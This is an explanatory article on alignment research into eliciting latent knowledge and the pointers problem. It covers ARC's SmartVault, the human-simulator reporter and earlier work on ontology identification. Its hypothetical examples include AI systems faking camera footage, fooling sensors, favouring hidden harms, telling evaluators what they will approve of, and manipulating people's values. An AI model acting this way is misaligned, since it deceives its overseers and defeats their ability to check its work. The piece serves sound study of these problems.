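# Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the Pointers Problem

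## World models, latent variables and the origin of the two problems

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and the pointers problem are two open problems in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Both arise because a person and a machine can describe the same world in different terms. A person thinks in terms of diamonds, fevers and friends, but a program trained to predict what a camera will show has internal variables that nobody chose and that may match none of those concepts. The pointers problem is the problem of working out what the things in a person's model of the world correspond to, either in the world itself or in another model of it. ELK is the problem of training such a program to report what it has inferred, including facts that the camera will never show.

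John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, stated the pointers problem in 2020. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, posed ELK in December 2021. By then other researchers had been working on problems closely related to both for a decade.

### Inferring what nobody sees

A parent takes a child's temperature and the thermometer shows 38.5 °C. The reading is an *observable*, a variable the parent sees directly. The fever is a *latent variable*, which the parent infers but never sees. Most of what people think about is latent. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) counts trees, rocks and cars among the latent variables, because the eye receives only light and the mind infers the rest. Atoms are latent too, and even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

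A *world model* is an internal model that an agent or program uses to predict what it will observe. One convenient way to write it down is a *Bayes net*: a graph with a node for each variable, arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and a probability distribution for each node given its parents. The smallest useful net for the sick child has two nodes, with an arrow from fever to reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child in ten has a fever, and that the thermometer reads high for 95% of feverish children and 5% of the others. *Inference* then runs against the arrow, from the reading back to the fever:

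$$P(\text{fever}\mid\text{high}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.95}{0.1\times 0.95+0.9\times 0.05}\approx 0.68$$

A second high reading raises the probability to about 0.98 if the two readings err independently. The model can also include a node for hot tea, with arrows into both readings. Suppose that after tea the thermometer reads high for 90% of healthy children and still for 95% of feverish ones. A parent who knows about the tea should then put the probability of fever at 0.11 after two high readings, barely above where it started. The readings are the same in both cases, but their likely cause, which is what the parent cares about, is different.

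The arithmetic takes a minute for a net this small, but it may be infeasible for a large one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) points out that sampling a random world from the top of the net downwards is easy, but working back from an observation can be hard because it means finding the observation's best explanation. The ideal calculation would list every possible world with its probability, and any real system would have to approximate this.

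### Two models of one stream of observations

A world model's *ontology* is the set of variables and concepts it uses to describe the world. Observations do not determine which ontology a model has. In the example of the child without the tea, a rival model could have no fever node. In this model the first reading is high 14% of the time, and the second is high 66% of the time after a high first reading and 5.5% of the time after a low one. The fever net implies the same figures, up to rounding, so no number of paired readings could favour one model over the other, even though only the fever net has a variable for whether the child has a fever.

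In milder cases, both ontologies contain the same thing in different forms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person whose model has a single node for a diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The machine's model has a node for every point $(x, y, z)$ in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. A *translation*, meaning a function from the machine's variables to the person's, is easy to write here. It finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of the person's values covers that point. This is easy only because the example specifies what the machine's nodes mean, whereas a trained network comes with no such specification.

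### Goals and predictors

A *utility function* gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. An agent with a utility function $U$ picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$, where the sum runs over the states $s$ in its world model. The agent's choice therefore depends on which variables in the world model determine $U$. A nursing robot whose utility rises as the thermometer reading falls can raise its utility by dipping the thermometer in ice water. A robot whose utility depends on the fever itself gains nothing by doing this, but to build it, somebody has to specify which part of the robot's world model represents the fever.

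A programmer who writes the world model by hand can point to the right variable, but this is not possible with a *learned predictor*. In ARC's running example, a building full of sensors and actuators protects a diamond. The predictor takes camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error between these predictions and the real footage. Because this error is measured only on observables, training does not directly push the latent variables toward a form that people can read.

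The predictor may well still contain this information. If it predicts an image of a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera, then Christiano and colleagues argue that something in its internal state must reflect the tampering. In this sense, the model "knows" a fact that it never shows in its output. To get a clear test case, they assume that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net. They expect a real predictor to be messier, and doubt that this would make honest answers any easier to get.

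### A decade of neighbouring problems

The literature starts with de Blanc (2011), who asked in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* what an agent should pursue once it replaces the ontology in which its programmers defined its goal. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its utility function no longer has the input it was defined on.

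The programmers defined a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ on the states of the old ontology $O_0$, but the agent now uses a new ontology $O_1$. De Blanc proposed finding a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ from new states to old ones, chosen so that the two models match as closely as possible in structure, and using the composition $U\circ\phi$ as the new utility function. Defining utility over sense data would avoid the crisis, because a change of ontology doesn't affect sense data. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, works this way. De Blanc rejected this option because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

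The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute when de Blanc wrote there, took up the question. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asked how to find the things that a goal mentions inside an arbitrary model of the universe, and gave this problem its lasting name, ontology identification. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Even if its goal is defined precisely, such as making diamond, scored by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time, the problem is to identify which part of a given program represents carbon. Soares thought it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it contains something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but expected the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

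Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, examined the same goal in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* and identified two sources of trouble. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know that but not how the agent's model represents them. An imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic shows how badly the first problem can turn out. Its designers allow it only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, so that a simple routine can count the diamonds in any of them. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis still open to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on ours.

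Yudkowsky called the missing repair "utility rebinding" and wrote that no candidate formula for it existed, although de Blanc had offered one for small finite models. The second source of trouble matters more for what came later. Yudkowsky expected that, long before an agent discovers new physics, it will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and the old counting routine will stop working. An ordinary learned model poses this problem from the start.

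Rebinding can also force a moral choice. Someone who values "persons" and then learns that minds have parts must decide how much a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts but not others, counts. Arbital treats this as the same kind of question as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for a diamond maximizer. These questions are probably not all one problem. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argued that the name "ontology identification" covers many problems of different difficulty, each with its own method.

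A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objected to the set-up because the diamond example is so simple that it leads people to write the goal into the agent's ontology by hand, which the commenter said everyone agrees is a dead end. If the agent instead learned what "diamond" refers to, the concept should adjust along with its beliefs about physics. This is a good objection, but it moves the difficulty to getting the agent to learn the concept.

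In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky asks how a learner can attach a concept to the thing that people label and not to the process of labelling. One person puts objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The strawberry causes the press by way of the second person's eyes, judgement and finger. Suppose that this person once slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory about what makes the button go down accounts for every label, including this one, which no theory about strawberries can explain. The more a learner understands about people and buttons, the better the wrong concept fits the labels. Christiano and colleagues later called this essentially the same counterexample as the central one in their own report.

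In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) asked how training data can give a machine learning system a goal about its environment, so that it does not count fooling all its sensors as success. They called this the problem of generalizable environmental goals. In their example, a system has to put a sandwich in a room, but it might instead show the camera a photograph of one, lay a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the human into pressing the approval button. More sensors would make the deception harder but would not rule it out. They suggested comparing states by the future observations they would lead to, since a system that moved its camera would find out that the sandwich was paper. This fails if the system builds itself a virtual-reality box that fakes all later observations as well. For that case they suggested using features of the world that can change only slowly,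 because just before entering the box the system could still have looked and found no sandwich. They left this idea for others to formalize.

In posts on "stable pointers to value", which began in 2017, Abram Demski asked how to point a system at what people want without giving it an incentive to tamper with the pointer. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns a world model purely by predicting. A separately trained classifier reads the state of that model, not the camera image, and decides whether it contains, say, a properly built bridge. Retraining the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes resolves the ontological crisis. But "what humans labelled as building a bridge" fits those examples at least as well as "building a bridge" does, and no further example can separate the two, because it would need both a positive and a negative label. ELK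 starts from nearly the same design, a predictor with a second trained part that reads its internals.

Wentworth borrowed the word "pointers" from Demski, though he wasn't sure they meant the same thing by it. *The Pointers Problem* asks which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in an agent's own model. The question matters because human values depend on those latent variables. In its report a year later, ARC asked how to train a predictor to report what it knows about events off camera.

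Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's researchers were interested in the problem long before they were. They use "ontology identification" for the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and focus on it as a crucial part of ELK. They describe the pointers problem as "essentially equivalent" to it. De Blanc and Yudkowsky considered an agent that was still revising its model of physics, whereas Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that has finished training. They also require good answers only in cases as clear as a tampered camera, which excludes cases like the chimpanzees.

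The problem also changed form. De Blanc wanted the whole composition $U\circ\phi$, a goal that the agent could act on. Wentworth wanted the inputs to a utility function that an AI could learn. A system that only answers questions needs the translation $\phi$ but not $U$, because the people who hear the answers can judge for themselves whether they like what the answers describe. ARC still wants to use those answers to define goals, so the utility function remains part of the plan, although it is no longer part of the problem statement.

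## The pointers problem: values as functions of latent variables

*The Pointers Problem* makes the problem precise by replacing the person with an idealized decision-maker. This agent updates its beliefs perfectly, always picks the action it expects to be best, and is separate from its environment, so human irrationality causes none of the difficulties that follow. In 2020, Wentworth thought the problem was the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates people. He thought the difficulty lay in pointing to values rather than in the values themselves.

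### A textbook agent

The agent's world model is a causal graph over variables $X$, which is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes. One of the variables, $X_a$, is the agent's own action. The agent picks the value $x_a$ that maximizes

$$E[u(X)\mid do(X_a=x_a)]$$

where $u$ is its utility function and "do" means that the agent sets the variable instead of observing it. A parent who sees a low thermometer reading learns something about the fever, but a parent who gets the low reading by dipping the thermometer in ice water learns nothing.

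All of this is standard. The difficulty comes from the further assumption that most of the variables in $X$ are latent and that $u$ depends mostly on those. The 2026 forum post *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* defends the Bayesian idealization. A capable mind may behave much like a system that contains a causal graph with probability tables, even though nobody expects to find one inside a brain.

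One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that the idealization makes the problem look harder than it is. The commenter argued that real people have no single set of true values, just as $\pi$ has no single true rational approximation, since 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more precise. On this view, we can only ask an AI to model people in some reasonable way and satisfy the values in that model. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot with a utility function written into its code. An observer can describe the robot as circuits or as software and ascribe different goals to it at each level, yet "the utility function I hard-coded" still refers to one definite thing. The example shows that many levels of description do not by themselves make values ambiguous, but it leaves open whether people have anything as definite as the robot's code.

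### Valuing what one never thinks about

A person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. Wentworth accounts for this with *lazy evaluation*, a programming technique in which an expression is computed only when its result is needed. For example, a few lines of code can define an infinite list, and the computer works out only the entries that are used. An agent can similarly model a world much larger than its memory by storing rules that generate the variables and computing only the variables relevant to the current question.

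The utility function works lazily too. In a later review of the post, Wentworth takes a utility that is a sum, $u(X)=\sum_i f(X_i)$, and a decision that affects only $X_3$. The difference between two actions $a$ and $b$ is then

$$E[u\mid do(a)]-E[u\mid do(b)] = E[f(X_3)\mid do(a)]-E[f(X_3)\mid do(b)]$$

All the other terms cancel, so the agent can choose correctly without computing them. Wentworth concludes that people probably never evaluate their values, and only compare options that differ in a few respects.

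This limits what an AI can learn by watching. If nothing the agent does affects the stranger, then nothing it does can reveal how much it cares about the stranger. Behaviour is also ambiguous about the latent variables that the agent does affect, as a short derivation in the comments shows. Let $o$ be what the agent has observed and $l$ the latent variables. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes

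$$u'(o,a)=\sum_l P(l\mid o, do(a))\,u(o,a,l)$$

Summing over the latent variables leaves $u'$, a function of only observations and actions. A second agent that has $u'$ as its utility function, and doesn't care about anything latent, will act the same as the first agent in every situation.

Two parents illustrate this, again with invented numbers. The first values giving medicine to a feverish child at 10, giving it to a healthy child at −5, and giving none at 0. With the same thermometer as before, medicine is worth about $0.68\times 10-0.32\times 5\approx 5.2$ after a high reading and −4.9 after a low one. The second parent doesn't care about fevers and assigns 5.2 to giving medicine after a high reading and −4.9 to giving it after a low one. Both give medicine after every high reading and never after a low one. Suppose an AI helper knows, as the parents do not, that the child has just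 drunk hot tea. For the first parent, medicine after a high reading is now worth about −3.4, so the helper should withhold it, but for the second it is still worth 5.2, so the helper should give it. The helper can't tell from a parent's past behavior which of these two sets of values that parent has.

### The definition

Wentworth defines the problem as the question of what, if anything, the agent's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means in terms definite enough to build into an AI's objective. If the AI's model has variables $Y$, then for each latent variable $X_i$ that the person values, we want a function $g_i$ such that $g_i(Y)$ gives the value of $X_i$. The AI could then pursue $u(g(Y))$, which has the same form as de Blanc's $U\circ\phi$. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the problem shortens this to finding the function that takes the chair in a model to the chair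 in the world, which is easier to remember but omits the question of what makes one such function the right one.

The name comes from how an agent experiences the variables in its model. To the agent, a tree feels like a thing in the world that it can walk up to and learn about, not like a variable. The variable therefore acts as a pointer, and the problem is to find what it points to. Wentworth argues that without an answer, even the phrase "an AI that learns human values" has no clear meaning. Learning those values would be like learning to imitate grep, a text-search program, without access to text or any way to take it as input.

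A latent variable can fail to be a usable input to the AI's objective in several ways:

- It may correspond to nothing in the AI's model or in the world, as with ghosts.
- The person may never have estimated it, because lazy evaluation never called for it.
- The person's observations may not determine it. A happy smile and a forced one can look the same in every photograph.
- The person's model as a whole may predict badly, which casts doubt on everything inferred with it.

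These call for different remedies. More time to think helps when the person has never estimated a variable, and better evidence helps when the observations don't determine its value. Neither helps if the variable corresponds to nothing in the world. Wentworth accepts that some pointers have no target, but thinks many have one. For example, trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different world model could discover this pattern too, because it would help the alien make predictions.

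### The estimate and the thing estimated

The agent maximizes $E[u(X)]$, its own estimate of its utility, but it wants $u(X)$ itself to be high, and the two can differ forever. Wentworth's review gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If they leave your name off, you have not got what you wanted, although you may never find out. Expected utility theory allows for this because it does not require the agent ever to learn the values of the variables that its utility depends on.

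Wentworth's post opens with an example of what happens when an AI optimizes the estimate. To learn what a person values, the AI shows the person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Few of the pictures show any sign of it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a similar world without the genocide. In other worlds, the mass graves have reached the news and the pictures include the broadcasts, so the person ranks these worlds low. The AI concludes that people mind mass killings that make the news, and it prefers worlds in which the killings stay hidden.

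An obvious fix is to have the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of their results. The AI then maximizes $E[u(X)\mid do(X_{AI}=x)]$, where the expectation has to use the person's model because $u$ is defined only there. This works if the person can compute the consequences of each action, has a model accurate enough to get them right, and can represent the action itself in that model. People fall short on all three. For example, someone who lived before modern biology could not have represented genetic engineering in their model.

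Wentworth points out that the story of the hidden killings also assumes there is a real value of $u(X)$ for the person's estimate to be wrong about. This is easy to accept for killings, but much less so when the variables may correspond to nothing physical. He even calls talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" a type error, meaning that it applies a function to the wrong kind of input. A later post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggests a way to soften this claim. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can discover facts about him because the books describe him consistently. The post claims that human values are fictional in the same sense and that people can still learn about them. A person could then be mistaken about their own values, but an AI would still need to know which events in the world satisfy them.

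### Whose model should the AI use?

An AI trying to help a person can plan with the person's world model or with its own better one. The person's model contains every variable the person values, but it may predict badly, and the plans will then go wrong. The AI's model may not contain those variables. For example, a physician in 1600 might want the patients' four humours to be in balance. An assistant that uses the physician's model will bleed people, and one that uses modern medicine will have no variable for the balance of the humours.

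Jacob Steinhardt had earlier warned that if an AI's model of the world is wrong, its inferences about human values may be wrong too. Wentworth considers the problem worse than that, because designers can try to improve the AI's model but can't choose a person's model, which contains the inputs to that person's utility function.

Demski endorsed the post in a comment but questioned the second option. If an AI had a perfect copy of your utility function but believed that the moon is made of blue cheese, you would not trust its plans, and from your own point of view you would be right. Demski therefore wants the AI to take over the person's *prior*, the beliefs they start from before seeing evidence, along with their utility function. This needn't make the AI stupid, because if the person's prior would lead them to trust a machine-learned model after examining it, an AI with the same prior would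 come to trust that model too. When Demski proposed something similar earlier, readers objected strongly that human beliefs are too irrational to use this way. Demski now answers that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may be quite unlike the one they actually have.

In a review of Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy formalizes this idea. A person who is still learning has many hypotheses about the world, and the utility function has to apply to all of them. The review starts from a fixed, loose ontology with states $S_{ont}$ and a reward function $r$ on those states. Each hypothesis has its own, more detailed set of states $S$ and an interpretation map $\iota: S\to S_{ont}$, so the reward in that hypothesis is $r\circ\iota$. The utility function then still has inputs when the person is wrong about how the world works. However, the person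 can consider only hypotheses that have such a map. The dilemma therefore remains in the cases that made it look hard, such as that of the physician, who is no better off after learning modern medicine unless something in it maps onto the humours.

### Five problems under one name

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about what the problem was. In January 2021, Demski published a follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, which separates five issues. All five matter because an approximate measure stops being a good guide once something optimizes for it strongly (Goodhart's law).

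- *Amplified values.* People can't take in a whole world, or even an adequate summary of one, so the option that looks best to them may not be the best. It is unclear what it would mean to evaluate their values better than they can. One proposal is to have AIs debate the options in front of a human judge.
- *Compressed pointers.* Nobody can write down human values in full. Designers have to give the system something short, such as a loss function (the quantity that training reduces), that leads it to learn the rest.
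- *Identifiability.* Many different values fit the same behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this and can even select the exact opposite of what the person wants.
- *Ontology mismatch.* An AI with an exact copy of a person's values still can't act on them if they refer to variables that its own model lacks.
- *Manipulation.* A system that has to satisfy human values while it is still uncertain about them may gain by changing people's values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

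According to Demski, Wentworth used "the pointers problem" to mean mainly ontology mismatch and partly amplified values. This is a fair reading of the definition, although the post covers other problems too. For example, its argument about the stranger whose happiness no choice affects concerns identifiability. Wentworth attributes such failures to one cause, that utility depends on latent variables. Demski's list suggests that removing this cause would not be enough, since an AI that could translate perfectly between its ontology and ours might still manipulate us.

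Demski also doubts that translation is quite the right goal. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. Demski proposes a different test, from the perspective of the person being helped. That person should believe that the AI's estimate of a latent variable correlates robustly with the variable's true value. Correlation with the person's own estimate is the wrong target, because an AI can achieve it by fooling the person.

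The sick child example shows how much the two targets can differ. The parent's guess about the fever from one thermometer reading is right 95% of the time. Suppose the AI can also see a blood test that is right 99% of the time, with errors independent of the thermometer's. An AI that reports the blood test is right more often than one that repeats the parent's guess, but it agrees with the parent only 94% of the time. Training for agreement would therefore select the less accurate AI, which repeats the guess and is a simple version of what ARC calls a human simulator. The parent can work out these figures from what they already believe about the two tests, so they have good reason to trust the AI's estimate above their own. Demski makes the same point with the example of a psychiatrist who understands depression far better than the patient does.

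Wentworth had come to a similar view and thought that a test of this kind is needed at some level. But the test is about what people believe, and people can be wrong about an AI. Demski answers that they can examine its design as well as its behaviour, including for signs that it is trying to deceive them. Such an examination works for a blood test, because a laboratory can measure its error rate against known cases. It is harder for a trained network when nobody can check the latent variable independently.

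### Does a shared concept already amount to a pointer?

The longest exchange under Wentworth's post is about the problem's scope. A commenter whom Wentworth calls Richard argued that an advanced AI will have variables that match ours, and that we can find them by saying what we mean in English. Wentworth answered that even if such variables exist, people can't train the AI to act on them without knowing which they are or having some other way to single them out. An AI trained to get a person to press a button might know exactly what the person means by a request for a fusion power generator and still hand over a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

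Richard replied with a thought experiment in which you talk with an alien about human happiness until you both agree on what the word refers to, but the alien doesn't care whether humans are happy. If this is a pointers problem, it is very different from that of a child who believes in ghosts. Richard preferred to call it a motivation problem, so that alignment would consist of finding the right variables and then getting the AI to care about them. Richard also argued that under Wentworth's wider use of "pointer", what counts as a pointer depends on how the alien can be motivated. An English phrase would be enough for an alien that obeys any command it understands. One that learns by reward would need labelled examples, and one that could acquire human values only through brain surgery would need somebody to identify the right neurons. Richard thought that "pointer", used this way, meant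 something closer to a whole alignment scheme.

Wentworth considers the question of whether a concept has a counterpart to be a "strict subset" of the pointers problem. A counterpart makes a pointer possible in principle, but someone still has to construct the pointer. He thought that Richard's aliens all pose the same task of making sure that the command, the examples or the neurons pick out what we want and nothing else. Getting the AI to follow a specification once it has one is a separate problem. Wentworth regards the pointers problem as most of *outer alignment*, the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want.

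The alien example does show that people have been using one name for two problems. Richard's version needs only the first part of Wentworth's definition, the correspondence between variables, whereas Wentworth's reply relies on the second part, how to turn that correspondence into an objective. But Richard's example also assumes that the conversation has succeeded. Another commenter pointed out that "the AI understands what I mean" can mean that its concept and mine pick out the same things in the world, or only that it is very good at predicting how I will respond to words. A long conversation tests those predictions directly, but it is evidence that the concepts match only in the cases that the two parties thought to discuss.

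A later commenter thought that language models had settled the matter, since a person can ask one to pass the butter and it will identify which butter they mean. This is evidence that English can convey much of what people want, but anyone at the table can see the result of passing the butter. In the cases of the hidden killings and the flawed generator, the person giving feedback cannot see what went wrong. An AI that has learned what people want can then behave differently from one that has learned what they will approve of, even though both receive the same feedback.

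## Eliciting latent knowledge: the direct translator and the human simulator

The same gap between the truth and what people will approve of appears in ELK, where the system only has to answer questions. It can report what it has inferred or what a person watching would conclude. Christiano and colleagues study the difference through a single question, whether a diamond is still in its room.

### The SmartVault

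The SmartVault, the building that guards the diamond, can stop sophisticated robberies if someone operates its actuators in the right combinations. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know these combinations, so an AI chooses the actions. The AI searches for a good plan by trying many sequences of actions on the predictor. A second model, trained on people's ratings, scores how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best score.

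A person can follow some of these sequences step by step, but others are so complicated that the person can only rate the footage. A plan that stops the robber then scores no better than one that loses the diamond and fakes the picture. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a crude example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Even an AI that could easily catch the thief would be rated just as highly for helping with the tape.

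Christiano and colleagues would rather question the predictor than rely on adding cameras, because a capable enough system might fool every camera and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. The predictor must account for tampering to forecast the footage correctly, so they add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

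The reporter must learn from answers that people supply, and people can supply them only when they know what happened. The obvious training strategy is to start by letting a weak AI run the vault, because its plans are easy to follow and people notice when it tampers with a sensor. People label these scenarios, the reporter learns from the labels, and its designers hope that it will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues also require that training the whole system take about as much computation as training the predictor alone, and that the result run about as fast and predict about as well. Otherwise, developers would be tempted to do without the reporter.

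### Two procedures for answering a question

Suppose the predictor and the person both do inference in Bayes nets. The predictor's latent variables are $z$, and the person's are $h$, which include the diamond's location. Both nets also contain the observables $o$, which are the first part of the video, the action sequence and the rest of the video.

The *direct translator* starts from what the predictor has inferred about $z$. It applies a translation $\tau$ to get values for the person's variables, $h=\tau(z)$, and answers from whichever of these the question is about. Its probability that the diamond is safe is

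$$\sum_z P_{AI}(z\mid o)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau(z)\text{ has the diamond in the room}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The *human simulator* takes only the observables from the predictor. It then does inference in the person's net, as the person would after watching the video, and reports

$$P_H(\text{diamond in the room}\mid o)$$

The direct translator fills in the person's variables with what the person ought to believe, and the human simulator fills them in with what the person would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022, illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because its input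 is the same, while the direct translator answers "yes" only in the first.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what $\tau$ should do, or even why it should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the person's net. They also give an example in which $\tau$ is clear, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor has learned the rules and assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid. The imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the counts with objects, such as a small one that moves diagonally, which is really a pattern of five live cells. The direct translator checks each history for this pattern and adds up the probabilities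 of the histories that have it in the right place at the right time. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them, without ever checking for the pattern.

### One video, two answers

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two reporters can be. Before the video, a person thinks that the diamond will probably stay safe, that a theft would probably show on camera, and that a faked picture is very unlikely. The video then shows the diamond on its pedestal, which rules out a theft with an honest camera. The person's probability that the diamond is safe becomes

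$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.001}\approx 0.999$$

The predictor has the same video as the person, but it can also predict the effects of the action sequence, which the person sees only as a long list of motor commands. It infers that these commands almost certainly feed a stored picture to the camera while the robber leaves.

| What happened | Person before the video | Person after the video | Predictor after the video |
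|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| Stolen, camera honest | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen, picture faked | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

When asked for the probability that the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers 0.999 and the direct translator answers 0.02, so they would also give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If training produces the simulator, the search will again favour plans that fake the video. The person watching the video hasn't made a reasoning error, so asking them to watch more carefully wouldn't help.

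The translator's "no" will be wrong in the 2% of such cases where the diamond is still there, but it is still honest by the definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), where an honest answer is the one most probable according to the system's own beliefs. The paper gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats their wrong offside call is mistaken but not dishonest. The goal of ELK is this kind of honesty, so a reporter that passes on the predictor's own errors has still done what it was meant to do.

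### Why the labels don't decide between them

Let $y(x)$ be the true answer in training scenario $x$ and $\ell(x)$ the label that a person gives it. The human simulator runs the same procedure that produced the labels, so it answers $\ell(x)$ every time. The direct translator answers $y(x)$ whenever the predictor has worked out what happened, which we can assume for simple training scenarios. If the loss is the fraction of answers that disagree with the labels, then

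$$\text{loss(simulator)}=0,\qquad \text{loss(translator)}=\text{fraction of scenarios with }\ell(x)\neq y(x)$$

When the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have zero loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network to reduce its loss, could then produce either one, and more labels of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

When the labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the direct translator does. Suppose that nobody selects easy scenarios for training, and that a million scenarios occur at the rates the person expects. About 901,000 videos will show a diamond, but in about 1,000 of those the diamond will actually be gone. The person labels all 901,000 as safe. If the predictor detects the fakes, the direct translator's answers will disagree with the labels in those 1,000 scenarios, while the simulator's will match every label. Using a weak AI whose tampering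 is obvious removes these labeling mistakes, but it also removes the only scenarios in which the two reporters gave different answers.

Only mistakes that follow a pattern favour the simulator in this way. If a labeller sometimes presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict the error, so both are penalised equally.

Yudkowsky had seen such mistakes, like the scarf labelled as a strawberry, as the main difficulty. Christiano and colleagues think several measures could make them rare enough. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could recheck or discard the few labels that most influence what the reporter learns. How rare the mistakes must be depends on how much data the reporter needs. Getting a billion labels without a mistake would require an error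 rate below one in a billion, but a reporter that needs only 10,000 labels could tolerate any rate well below one in 10,000. None of these measures helps with the tie, so Christiano and colleagues work on that first and assume perfect labels.

Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both results. They represent training as a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with added nodes for the AI's decisions and its reward. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an AI can learn how they arise, every AI that earns the highest possible reward under all changes to its environment is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the method is indifferent between AIs that do equally well on the training scenarios.

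That proviso makes the result weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that rewarding behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't cover methods that prefer some networks for their internal structure, since those methods are not indifferent. The proof also assumes that the person and the AI have the same variables, so $\tau$ just copies each value. The simulator is therefore a danger even when no translation is needed. A harder translation increases the danger because the honest reporter has more work to do.

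### What it means for the predictor to know

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder can object that this world is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter in it. The breaker is allowed to choose an unlikely world, because Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works whatever the predictor turns out to be like. To win, the breaker must show that the system gave a clearly bad answer despite knowing a better one.

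They have no formal definition of "knowing" and don't expect one until the problem is solved. Instead they list informal criteria. A case that meets all of them is strong evidence against a training strategy, although a system might know something without meeting every one. Suppose that the reporter says the diamond is safe when it has been stolen. The main criteria then apply as follows:

- *The question is about something definite in the world.* The diamond is either in the room or not. ARC sets aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.
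- *The two answers are far apart.* Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.02 meet this criterion easily.
- *The fact has effects that people roughly understand.* A working camera pointed at the pedestal will show the diamond if it is there.
- *The AI understands how people use the words.* It can predict what they would say about diamonds and rooms, including in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly when they can check.
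- *The fact matters for the AI's task.* In ordinary scenarios, the footage depends on where the diamond is, so a predictor that ignored this would predict badly.
- *Something inside the predictor tracks the fact and improves its predictions.* This could be an internal quantity that changes when the diamond leaves the room and that the predictor uses to forecast later footage.

A final criterion is that, in the scenario in question, the AI's prediction must have a much lower loss in the real world than it would if the reporter's bad answer were true, and the internal quantity must explain the difference. The question "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" meets this criterion. Without the tampering, the camera would have shown the robber taking the diamond, and a forecast of an undisturbed room would have been badly wrong.

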